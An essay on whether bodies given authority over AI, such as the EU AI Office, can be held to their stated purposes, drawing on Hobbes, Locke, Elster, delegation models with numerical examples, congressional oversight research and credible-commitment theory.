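# Can delegated authorities be held to their stated purposes? Commitment devices and the oversight of advanced AI

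## What it means to grant power for a stated purpose

People who fear a powerful technology often propose giving some body authority over it for a limited purpose. The European Union has done this with artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has had the power to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The law also specifies large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, including cyberattacks, manipulation of people, incidents with chemical, biological or radioactive material, damage to basic rights,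 and loss of human control over models.

The office first used its power in late August, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security and another about copyright and training data, which went to more than 30 companies. In each request, the office must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the fines for misleading answers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

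The law and every letter state the purpose, but the office could still depart from it. The office can obtain detailed accounts of how American companies build and secure their best models. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, has both "Tech Sovereignty" and "Security" in her title, and Help Net Security notes that the Commission has been pushing hard for tech sovereignty. Using a safety request to help European competitors would violate the purpose for which the power was granted. This abuse is hypothetical, but somebody has to be able to say what would prevent it.

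Delegation happens when one party (the principal) grants another (the agent) power to act on its behalf. Lawyers, ministries and babysitters are all agents in this sense, which is unrelated to the use of "agent" for software. The mandate is the stated purpose and limits attached to the grant. Discretion is the range of choices the agent may make without asking the principal. An overseer is any body, public or private, with authority to inspect, restrict or direct AI development.

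Some discretion is unavoidable. John Locke gave the usual reason in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), while discussing why a king might decide when a parliament meets. A government's founders can't foresee events well enough to fix the dates forever, so they have to trust the judgment of someone present at the time.

Mandates vary widely in how much they specify. In October 2026 President Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" and, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported, put his intelligence director in charge. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that he gave it aims (American leadership in AI, and the protection and improvement of American lives) without saying what powers it would have. It is hard to show that such a body has broken its mandate, because almost nothing would count as a breach.

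Power over AI is usually delegated more than once. The public elects a legislature, the legislature empowers an agency, and the agency relies on outside evaluators; The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* mentions a panel of 60 independent experts supporting the AI Office. The public also lets a company build a model, through law and custom, and the company leaves the safety checks to an internal team. Each delegation adds discretion. But Locke thought a legislature could not pass its law-making power on to anyone else, since it held that power only by delegation from the people.

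### Hobbes and Locke on whether a ruler can break the grant

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a state's ruler can't break a mandate, because the ruler isn't a party to the covenant that grants the power and so has promised nothing. The people make this covenant with each other. Each agrees to authorise everything that some man or assembly will do, so long as the others agree to the same. Their purpose is to live in peace and have protection.

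Hobbes argues that a ruler can't be bound by a promise to his subjects. Before the covenant, the crowd is not yet a "people" he could contract with. Separate contracts with each person would be void once he held power, because each subject has authorised his acts, so any act a subject complained of would be that subject's own. If one subject said the ruler had broken the terms and another said he hadn't, there would be no judge to decide between them, and they would return to the fighting they set up the state to escape. Covenants are "but words, and breath" unless the public sword enforces them, and the ruler holds that sword.

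Hobbes turns the stated purpose into a source of more power. He reasons that whoever has a right to the end has a right to the means, so the sovereign judges what peace requires, down to which books people may publish. He concedes that a sovereign can act wickedly, but not unjustly towards people who authorised the act. The purpose limits the sovereign only when he can no longer protect his subjects, because they then stop owing him obedience. To those who find this frightening, Hobbes replies that a ruler gains nothing by weakening his subjects, since his strength lies in their vigour, and that the worst any government does is barely noticeable next to a civil war like the one England had just had.

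Locke treats the ruler as a trustee. A legislature has "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends". Those ends limit its power, and if it manifestly neglects or opposes them, it forfeits that power, which returns to the people who gave it. The people judge whether this has happened, because whoever appoints a deputy should judge whether the deputy acts well. Locke thinks this is obvious in private business and sees no reason for it to be different when the welfare of millions is at stake.

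Locke denies that this doctrine invites constant rebellion, because people put up with a great deal. They forgive blunders and bad laws, and they rise only when "a long train of Abuses", all tending the same way, makes the design plain. Nobody may use force where a court can still repair the injury. He compares a people under such a government to passengers whose captain keeps steering for Algiers, where they would be enslaved, however often wind and leaks push him off course. They needn't wait until they arrive, because telling people that they may act once they are in chains is, he says, mockery rather than relief.

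Locke agrees with Hobbes that there can be "no Judge on Earth" between a people and a ruler who has all the force on his side. Locke's "appeal to Heaven" means, in practice, taking up arms. Hobbes thinks that is the worst thing that can happen, but Locke thinks it is worse for people not to have the option.

An AI regulator is a subordinate authority, which is an easier case and one on which Locke and Hobbes mostly agree. Locke says that subordinate officers have only the authority expressly delegated to them, that all of them answer to some other power, and that a legislature can take back the execution of its laws and punish maladministration. Hobbes likewise lets the sovereign set limits on the bodies beneath it. A mandate can therefore hold when a stronger power above the agent is willing to enforce it. Problems arise when an agent has no power above it, or when an overseer has grown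 so strong or so useful that nobody above it will overrule it.

Locke's final remedy, revolution, is also blunt. Locke admits that isolated cases of injustice don't move people to revolt, so a ruler who wrongs only a few of them at a time can go on for a long while. Much constitutional design tries to provide remedies between complaint and revolution. In *The Lockean Constitution*, Jenkins draws on Locke to oppose modern theories that put some executive decisions beyond review, and stresses the legislature's role in checking the executive. Republican philosophers go further and object to any uncontrolled power to interfere, even if its holder never uses it. They call subjection to such power domination.

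### Ulysses and the mast

Another approach is to make the betrayal impossible in advance, or to arrange in advance to penalise it. Such an arrangement is called a commitment device, and the standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast so that the ropes will hold him when his judgement fails, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He also plugs their ears with wax so that they can't hear the song or him.

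Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, built a general account on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, binding yourself means doing something now that makes you more likely to do some other thing later. The act has to work through something in the outside world, so a firm resolution doesn't count. It must also be easier than holding out later without help. In *Ulysses Revisited*, part of a later book, Elster stresses how unusual this is. People normally prefer to have more money, more jobs to choose from and more potential spouses, and they gain by throwing options away only in special cases.

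The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote that Julius Caesar, after winning a civil war, found letters to his rival Pompey from men who had seemed neutral or hostile to Caesar. He burned them to avoid any possibility of anger. This was better than promising not to hold the letters against anyone, partly because it also prevented his successors from using them.

The American economist Thomas Schelling studied self-binding as part of bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), people who tie their own hands usually do so to make someone else believe them, not to guard against their own weakness. In one example, a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, so that the kidnapper can ruin him if he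 talks. Another example is a company's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be. Both the victim and the company need a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe because whoever made it would lose by breaking it or could not break it.

Ulysses needs ropes because the song will derange him, but many promises fail without any derangement. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best for the planner when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a regulator tells AI companies that it won't fine them for any safety incident they report. The promise is its best policy at first, since it brings the reports in. Once they are in, fining the worst offenders looks better, because it punishes carelessness and the companies can't take the reports back. The regulator has wanted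 safety throughout, but the companies can predict that it will break its promise, so they keep quiet. If the regulator needs fresh reports every year, it has some reason to keep its word, though less when one incident is very serious. Governments have made central banks independent largely because promises about inflation have the same problem.

Many writers have thought that a state can bind itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza on the kings of Persia, whose subjects worshipped them as gods but who still could not repeal a law once it was established. By then, Elster had largely turned against the analogy he had made famous. He now argued that constitutions usually bind other people rather than those who write them. One generation restricts the next, or this year's majority restricts the party it expects to lose to.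 His *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2009) raises the possibility that legislators who write a constitution use it to bind others and so enlarge their own freedom of action.

Comparing a constitution to Ulysses's ropes has further problems. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, which says that even Elster now accepts how little the parable explains, argues that a people has no collective will until some rule exists for forming one. Hobbes's crowd, which is not yet a people, has the same difficulty. Ulysses, however, already had a plan when he called for the ropes. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks why a popular president would abide by a constitutional limit that stands in the way of what he wants now. Unlike a rope, which holds a man whether or not he respects it, a clause holds only if enough powerful people choose to act on it.

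In claims about AI, it matters whom a rule binds and how it is enforced. A law that forbids an agency to share company data binds the agency but not the legislature, which can amend the law next year. Whether the agency is bound in practice depends on who would notice a breach and what they could do about it.

### Four ways to leave a purpose

A body with a mandate can depart from its stated purpose in at least four ways, and a commitment device that blocks one may have no effect on the others.

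An agency's interests can change. One that began by caring about preventing accidents may come to care more about its budget, or about good relations with the companies it inspects. This is the case closest to Ulysses, and penalties can help because they change which actions are in the agency's interest.

A delegated authority's office can pass to a successor who never shared its stated purpose and isn't bound by a predecessor's personal promise. The successor is still bound by statutes and can't use letters the predecessor burned, but may lack the predecessor's good character. Someone can therefore trust the current head of an AI company or a regulator without trusting the office.

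A stated purpose can be reinterpreted without any change to its text. Hobbes's sovereign is the extreme case. He judges for himself what peace requires, so no one can ever show that he has departed from it. Clayton offers a milder case. The News International quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", and takes his argument to be that speed is itself a safeguard. He may be right. But if someone with a mandate to protect people can read it as a mandate to hurry, the mandate rules out little.

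Finally, a power, tool or dataset can spread to uses beyond the one for which it was introduced, which is called function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper on what it meant. His definition, which covers only data systems, is "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change has to be one of kind, and it has to happen in steps that each look like a small extension of the one before. On his account, people who complain of function creep are pointing out that what looked like a gradual extension included a change of kind, and are asking for the overdue debate about it.

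Eurodac partly fits Koops's definition. The EU built it as a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to help work out which country should handle each claim, and a 2013 regulation opened it to national police forces and to Europol, the EU's police agency. Its purpose clearly changed, but the change was hardly imperceptible, since the EU passed a law to make it. This is some reason to think that people use the term more broadly than Koops defines it.

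An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, raises a different objection to Koops. It argues that definitions like his treat creep as an exception, when the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and the risk exists whenever anyone holds data. If that is right, it is safest to limit what an overseer collects or builds, because a limit on later use has to withstand every new idea for using what already exists.

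Function creep is also the case Locke's theory handles worst. In his account, people act when they can see where their rulers are taking them, but function creep in Koops's sense is a change of purpose that nobody notices. An AI overseer's purpose could change this way without anyone intending it. For example, an inspector needs to test how well a model can break into computers to decide whether to restrict it. An intelligence service could run the same test to decide which model to use.

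## How much discretion to grant: a worked model

A legislature appoints inspectors because they will know things it doesn't, such as how well a particular model can break into computers. But their aims will also differ from the legislature's. They may be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an accident and hardly notice a needless delay. If the legislature restricts them tightly, it loses the use of their knowledge, but if it leaves them free, their own aims will also affect their decisions.

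*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the economic theory of this trade-off to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano developed it in 1991, and *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analysed a more general version. In these models the principal commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks the one it likes best. The principal has no other means of control, such as paying the agent to behave well.

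### The model with numbers

Suppose a law requires companies to test each new AI model before release, and someone has to decide how long the test should last. Let y be the length of the test in years, and let w be the length that is best for the legislature. The legislature knows only that w lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agency examines the AI model and learns w exactly. The legislature's loss is (y − w)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The agency would like y = w + b, where b is its bias. Let b be 0.2, so the agency always wants the test to last about ten weeks longer than is best for the legislature.

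The legislature could keep control and write a single test length into the law. The best choice is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If the legislature lets the agency decide freely, the test is always 0.2 too long and the loss is b², or 0.04. The loss under free delegation is less than half as large because a steady error of ten weeks does less harm than a fixed rule that is sometimes wrong by half a year.

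The legislature could instead ask the agency for w and then make the decision itself. But if the legislature believed the agency's report, the agency would add ten weeks to it, and if the legislature subtracted ten weeks, the agency would add more. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this kind of communication in 1982. In their model, an agency with a bias of 0.2 can credibly convey at most whether w is above or below 0.1. The legislature's average loss is then 0.061, so it does better by letting the agency decide than by asking for its advice.

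A ceiling that lets the agency choose any length up to 0.8 does better still. When w is below 0.6, the ceiling makes no difference and the loss is 0.04, as before. When w is above 0.6, the agency wants more than 0.8 but has to choose 0.8. In those cases w averages 0.8, so the ceiling is right on average and never wrong by more than 0.2. For any bias b up to 0.5, the best ceiling is 1 − b. The agency gets the length it wants in a share 1 − 2b of cases, with a loss of b² in each, and the other cases add (2/3)b³. The total is b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.029 here.

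The best ceiling rises as the bias shrinks. This is the usual rule that one should delegate more to an agent with similar aims, which political scientists call the ally principle. An agency with no bias needs no ceiling. At a bias of 0.5 the ceiling has come down to 0.5, the agency always chooses exactly that, and the legislature might as well have fixed the length itself. (There are exceptions to the rule, and some institutions deliberately give a power to someone with different aims.)

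A ceiling isn't always the best limit. Alonso and Matouschek show that an unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) find that the best sets of permitted decisions have a different structure when w can take only finitely many values. These sets approach Holmström's answer as the number of values grows.

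### An agency that changes after the grant

Now suppose the law passes with its ceiling of 0.8, and then a serious accident or a new director raises the agency's bias to 0.4. The table shows the legislature's average loss, with a more extreme case in the last column.

| Arrangement | Bias 0.2 | Bias 0.4 | Bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law fixes the length at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The agency decides freely | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.640 |
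| The agency decides, up to 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.088 | 0.173 |

The ceiling saves only 0.011 when the agency's bias is what the legislature expected, but 0.072, nearly seven times as much, when the bias has doubled. A limit can therefore seem hardly worth arguing for while everyone trusts the agency, yet become much more valuable if the agency's bias grows.

Under the old ceiling, the changed agency's loss of 0.088 is slightly worse than the fixed rule's 0.083. A legislature that noticed the change would therefore take the power back or lower the ceiling to 0.6, which would reduce the loss to 0.075. Until somebody notices, the ceiling limits the damage. However much caution the agency comes to want, the worst it can do is order 0.8 every time, at an average loss of 0.173.

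A ceiling protects only against tests that are too long. If the agency were captured, meaning that it came to serve the interests of those it regulates, it might want every test to be 0.4 too short. The ceiling would then have no effect, and the loss would be 0.16, the same as with no limit. A floor of 0.2 would hold that loss to 0.088. Until then, the floor would not add to the loss, because an agency that leans towards caution never wants a test that short. But a legislature that thinks only about its agency's present leanings will leave out the floor.

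A legislature, the principal here, may not know an agent's bias. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, if large errors hurt the principal disproportionately, it should set the same cap for every agent, whatever mix of agents it expects, rather than offer different terms to sort them by bias. A single cap suits public offices because the terms of the job stay the same when the officeholder changes.

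*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the principal knows how likely each value of w is. The principal instead minimizes the worst-case loss. With a bias of up to 0.5, no fixed set of permitted actions beats free delegation by this measure. The best rule is partly random. It always permits a default action, never permits an action slightly above it, and sometimes permits a higher range whose ends are set at random. The gap discourages padding because the agent will jump to the higher range only when it has a strong case for exceeding the default.

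By their formula, the worst-case loss falls from 0.04 to just over 0.039 at a bias of 0.2, and from 0.16 to 0.126 at a bias of 0.4. The gain comes from the lottery, and it is hard to imagine a legislature setting an agency's powers that way. Another of their results, which seems more useful, is that the same rule remains best when the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias. On this approach, a legislature should plan for the most biased agency it thinks possible, even if it expects a less biased one.

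### What the ceiling assumes

All these numbers depend on someone enforcing the ceiling. In the model, the agency can't choose 0.9. If it could do so without consequence, the ceiling would be useless. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a principal who has to sustain the arrangement over repeated dealings with a series of agents. Making a promise hold is a large problem of its own.

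Real laws contain limits like the one in the model. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, cite a US law that lets an agency set farm price supports only between 60 and 90 percent of "parity", a benchmark price. Without such a range, an agency can adopt any policy that the House, the Senate and the president can't agree to overturn. Policy can then move far from what they enacted, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. With the range, a court can strike down a support level of 95 percent even if Congress is deadlocked.

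A court can easily enforce this limit because it applies to something visible. A judge who knows nothing about farming can see that 95 is more than 90, and anyone can read the length of a test off the agency's order without knowing w. Purposes are harder to police. If the EU's AI Office used its safety requests to help European companies, the misuse wouldn't show up as too high a value of y, so somebody would have to find out what the office was doing. An agency that relied on AI systems for the value of w would likewise have to find out what those systems were doing.

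### Inspection and complaints

A legislature can inspect what its agency is doing, or it can wait for someone to complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these approaches police patrols and fire alarms. On patrol, legislators hold hearings and demand information whether or not anyone has reported trouble, which takes time and staff. With fire alarms, they rely on the groups affected by the agency's decisions to monitor it. Those groups usually know the subject well and are glad to tell their representatives when an agency acts against their interests.

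Many scholars had noticed that Congress rarely cut an agency's budget or rejected a nominee, and had concluded that it had little control. The fire-alarm theory offered another explanation, which is that officials may never defy Congress if they expect to be punished for it, leaving Congress with nothing to punish. This makes the theory hard to test, because Congress would seem idle whether it had perfect control or none.

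Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, later used new data to argue that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although he thinks Congress is poorly designed for the job.

Complaints also miss errors that benefit the people who could report them. Chicago Booth's *From 2005* (2005) points out that a guilty suspect has no reason to report the police officer who failed to arrest him. Officials who know that complaints bring scrutiny also learn to avoid them. In the testing example, a company will quickly protest a needlessly long test, but it won't report that its dangerous model got through in a week, and the people at risk may not know that the model exists. Complaints will therefore expose an agency that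 has become too strict much more reliably than one that the companies have captured, so detecting capture requires patrols.

An alarm does nothing unless a legislator responds, and Hall and Miler (2008) note that scholars know far less about why individual legislators step in than about the formal procedures. Epstein and O'Halloran (1995), in *A Theory of Strategic Oversight*, use a formal model to show that a group can win concessions just by threatening to sound an alarm, and that agencies often soften their proposals to get groups' support. They see this as partly helpful to Congress, since lobbyists tell it things it wouldn't otherwise know. But it also means that outcomes depend heavily on which groups have a voice.

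A legislature can try to choose those groups in advance. In 1987 McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that administrative procedures are a means of political control. When Congress sets up an agency, it also decides whom the agency must consult, what evidence it must consider and who can appeal. Congress can use these rules to favour the groups it meant the law to help, a practice that both critics and supporters call stacking the deck. The rules continue to have this effect after legislators have turned to other matters.

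*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested the idea on a reform of how Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency had to publish its proposals and invite comments. This requirement was supposed to make the agency most responsive to the doctors the reform was meant to benefit, but it responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall. This is a single case, and Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, but it suggests that a right to be heard can help whoever has most to lose, regardless of whom legislators meant to help.

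### When legislatures grant discretion

Epstein and O'Halloran measured how much discretion Congress gave away in 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of main provisions that delegated a decision to the executive. They then checked for 14 kinds of constraint, such as expiry dates, spending limits and required hearings, and reduced that share in proportion to how many the law contained. A law that delegates power in half its main provisions and contains seven of the 14 constraints scores 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

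The average score was only 0.18. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, many of them on taxes and social security, where legislators like to control who gets what. Nine scored above 0.5, including the law that created NASA. Half of the laws put a time limit on some delegated power and 55 percent required reports, but only 7 percent provided for outside review of the agency's work.

Congress gave less discretion to presidents it disagreed with, which fits the ally principle. When no single party controlled the presidency and both chambers, discretion was lower by 0.04, about a fifth of the average. Congress also gave more discretion in complex fields. This fits the model too, because doubling the range of possible values of w would quadruple the expected loss from a fixed rule but leave the loss from free delegation at b². AI is a complex field, so if this pattern holds, legislatures will give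 its overseers wide discretion where legislators are least able to tell whether overseers are using it well.

These scores are rough. *Delegating Powers*, the book-length version of the research, acknowledges that the coding depends partly on individual judgement. A clause granting sweeping emergency powers and a clause granting a minor power each count as one provision. A reporting requirement lowers the score as much as a congressional veto does, though a report may not change the policy at all. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, also doubt that the older measures capture delegation and constraint consistently over time, and build a new measure from spending laws instead.

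Newer studies use software to analyse statutes. In *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020) analysed the laws of all 50 US states from 1900 to 2000. Their program parses the grammar of each sentence, so it can distinguish "the governor shall act" from "the governor shall not". After a state introduced a merit-based civil service, which made officials harder to fire, legislators wrote about 15 percent more legal provisions into their statutes. They infer that legislators who could no longer punish officials afterwards gave them more detailed instructions beforehand. If legislators had trusted the new professionals more, the statutes should have become less detailed.

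The evidence for this is moderate. The estimate is a little over twice its standard error, and it falls below that in one alternative version. The number of permissions and delegations rose with the number of constraints, so a longer statute may not always mean less discretion. The same study found that states delegated more to governors when one party controlled the whole government, as Epstein and O'Halloran found for Congress. But the program used to count these provisions was much better at finding delegations than constraints. When Vannoni and colleagues checked it against an earlier researcher's hand counts for European laws, it accounted for 44 percent of the variation in delegations and only 6 percent of the variation in constraints.

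The pattern also appears outside the United States. Fabio Franchino, who made the hand counts, found that the EU's Council of Ministers delegates more to the Commission when the member states agree with each other. *Huber and Shipan Deliberate Discretion*, adambrown.info's reading notes on a comparative book by John Huber and Charles Shipan, reports that legislators in both presidential and parliamentary systems grant less discretion when they disagree with officials and more when they have other ways to control them. In the United States, Farhang (2021) finds that in more recent decades a polarised Congress has increasingly designed laws to limit presidents and agencies, and has written more detailed rules when it relies on courts to help enforce them.

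Legislators thus seem to follow the ally principle, but they apply it to the officials in office when they write the law. A party that controls the whole government will grant wide powers to a president it trusts, and those powers usually stay in the statute when the presidency changes hands. In the model, this is like leaving out the ceiling because the bias is 0.2 today. The legislature avoids an argument over a ceiling that is worth only 0.011 at that bias, but it risks a loss of 0.16 if a later president is more biased.

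## Why a promise to respect limits is hard to enforce

The ceiling in the delegation model works only if somebody can stop the agency from exceeding it. The state enforces ordinary contracts. If a builder takes a deposit and never turns up, the customer can sue, and if the builder ignores the judgment, officials will seize his property. A regulator can be held to its limits in much the same way, because courts and a legislature have authority over it. But when the state itself makes a promise, nobody stronger can enforce it. A court that rules against the government relies on the government to carry out the ruling.

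The economist Daron Acemoglu worked out some consequences in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The title refers to Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. If that were true of politics, bad policies would not last. Suppose a ruler's trade monopoly earns him 10 a year and costs his subjects 30. They could pay him 20 a year to give it up, leaving each side better off by 10.

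The bargain fails because neither side can trust the other. If the ruler keeps his power, he can take the payment and restore the monopoly next year. If he gives up that power, his subjects can stop paying because he can no longer make them. Harmful policies can therefore persist even when everyone knows they are harmful.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment on the same idea, in which players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when some players had more ways to do so than others, and even when using them required a shift in political power. But a state has no equivalent of the experimenter, who can enforce commitments in a laboratory.

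In *Federalist No. 48* (1788), one of the essays defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison called written limits on power "parchment barriers" and argued that the American states had relied on them far too much. Pennsylvania's constitution required the legislature to print public bills for people to consider before it passed them. It also protected trial by jury and fixed judges' salaries. A council that reviewed the government's conduct in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had broken all three rules.

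Virginia's constitution required the three branches of government to stay separate, but the judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, wrote of the legislators that 173 despots "would surely be as oppressive as one". He complained that they had got into the habit of directing the executive and deciding cases that belonged in court.

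Madison thought the framers of these constitutions had worried so much about kings that they forgot about legislatures. A legislature that polices an agency therefore needs limits of its own. Madison wanted each branch to have some control over the others. But a court or a president can restrain a legislature only if other people side with them in a conflict, and Madison's essay doesn't explain why people would.

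### How citizens can enforce a limit

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argued that even with no enforcer above the state, a limit lasts when officials find it in their own interest to respect it. Officials have that interest if they expect citizens to resist a breach together. But a breach usually hurts some citizens and not others, so citizens have trouble agreeing on when to resist.

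An original example, simpler than Weingast's model, shows the problem. In each round, a ruler can try to take 3 from one of two groups, the merchants or the farmers. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both groups resist. The table shows what each group gains or loses in a round when the ruler tries to take from the merchants.

| | Farmers resist | Farmers stay out |
|---|---|---|
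| Merchants resist | Merchants −1, farmers −1 | Merchants −4, farmers 0 |
| Merchants give in | Merchants −3, farmers −1 | Merchants −3, farmers 0 |

The farmers are better off staying out whatever the merchants do. The merchants can predict this, and resisting alone would raise their loss from 3 to 4, so they give in. If both groups had resisted, they would have lost 2 in total and avoided the loss of 3.

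The farmers may decide differently if they could be the next target. Suppose each group is the target in half of the later rounds. If both groups resist now, the ruler gives up for good. If the farmers stay out, the merchants will never help them, the taking continues, and the farmers lose an average of 1.5 in every later round.

How much this matters to them depends on their discount factor, δ, which is how heavily they weigh a loss in the next round compared with the same loss today. Their expected future losses are worth 1.5δ/(1 − δ) today. They lose 1 by resisting, so resisting is worthwhile if 1.5δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, or equivalently if δ is at least 0.4. This condition is fairly easy to meet. People who give a loss 5 percent less weight for each year of delay would meet it if rounds were less than about 18 years apart.

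A ruler can make the condition harder to meet by choosing the same victims again and again. If the farmers expect to be the target in only one later round out of ten, they need a discount factor of at least 0.77 to resist. If they expect never to be the target, they won't resist, however patient they are. The ruler can also raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.67 by always giving 1 of the 3 he takes to the group he has left alone.

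An AI overseer could divide its opponents the same way. If the EU's AI Office used its powers to harm only American developers, European developers would have little reason to protest and might well profit from keeping quiet.

Even if both groups care a great deal about the future, they may still never resist, because a group that expects the other to stay out would lose 1 by resisting and gain nothing. Each has to be confident that the other will act, so they need a shared idea of what counts as a breach. Madison's parchment can't stop a ruler by itself, but a written rule can supply that shared idea. If everyone knows that the king may not tax without Parliament's consent, each group has more reason to expect the other to resist when he does.

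Citizens, like courts, can enforce a rule most easily when a breach is visible. Merchants and farmers can see whether Parliament voted for a tax, but they could argue for years about whether a new police power serves "public safety". With function creep, they have no obvious moment to act, and the victims may recognise it long before anyone else does.

### Why a ruler might want to be removable

A ruler may also accept a limit because he needs help, and people hesitate to help someone who can cheat them afterwards. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models a leader who must win power in battle and then defend it against challengers. He needs captains to fight for him, but he can reward them only from the revenue he will control if he wins. Once he has won, the next battle may be years away, and he will be tempted not to pay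 them.

Whether the captains can trust their leader depends on what they can find out about each other. Myerson calls a leader absolute if he deals with every captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain will leave, but the others won't hear about it. Other leaders hold a court, where the captains meet regularly and notice when one stops coming. If the court is weak and the captains learn that the leader has cheated one of them, they all refuse to fight for him when the next challenger arrives. If it is strong, they bring him down immediately.

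If the unit of time in Myerson's numerical example is a year, the ruler collects 90 a year and faces a challenger every five years on average. Each battle costs a captain 5. When every leader has a strong court, each ends up with 30 captains and promises them 75 of the 90.

By Myerson's formulas, a ruler who pays his captains as promised can expect to gain 100 in present value. If his court were weak, he could keep the whole 90 every year until the next challenger beat him, which would be worth 360. The captains would expect this and refuse to fight for him. With a strong court, cheating would gain him nothing because he would fall at once, so the captains can believe his promise. A leader with a weak court can't raise an army once his rivals have more than about 16 captains, and for an absolute leader the limit is about 12.

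A leader who wants power therefore has a selfish reason to let his supporters depose him. But this protects only the supporters, because, as Myerson points out, a leader can cheat people whom the court regards as outsiders without losing anyone's trust. He thinks protection can spread, since courtiers may treat a breach of the constitution as a sign that the leader will cheat them too. One of his examples is English common law, which began to develop around 1160, when Henry II had to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally. Its protections began with the elite and later reached more of the population.

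Ivan the Terrible and Stalin are awkward cases for the theory because both terrorised their own courtiers. Myerson replies that an established tyrant can spread so much suspicion that nobody dares to organise against him. But he could not have recruited followers if they had known how he would rule, so his early supporters must have misjudged him. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because people often misjudge leaders. The argument also depends on rulers continuing to need willing supporters, and they might not if AI could do the supporters' work.

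### England after 1688

Weingast applies his theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, the best-known test of these ideas. Charles II and James II had weakened the Whigs, one of the country's two political factions, and the other faction, the Tories, had largely gone along with it. James then turned on the Tories too, and the two factions joined to remove him. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed things a king must not do, so both factions now had the same limits to defend.

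North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, looked for the effects in government borrowing. Someone who lends to a king gives up money now for only a promise, so lenders have every reason to judge the promise carefully. Before the revolution they had grounds to be wary. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years. The lenders didn't get their money back until 1628, under his son.

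North and Weingast argue that wanting to borrow again gave a king some reason to repay, but not enough. A king who might lose his throne in a war cares little about his credit ten years later. In terms of the merchants and farmers example, his discount factor falls just when he most wants the money. A king may also find someone else to borrow from. For example, Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

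After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament also began to set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 it invited those who subscribed to a large new loan to incorporate as the Bank of England, which then handled the government's loans. If the government had stopped paying its interest, the bank could not have kept lending to it.

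The king had reasons to accept all this. Parliament had already helped to dethrone two of his predecessors, and in return for its new powers it gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France.

North and Weingast also explain why Parliament didn't take up the king's abuses itself, something Madison later saw American legislatures do. Parliament could vote money only for purposes that the Crown had proposed, and independent courts could hold the government to its agreements. Parliament also represented many wealthy people who wanted the state to leave property alone. But North and Weingast note that the Crown grew weaker in the later eighteenth century and became less able to restrain Parliament.

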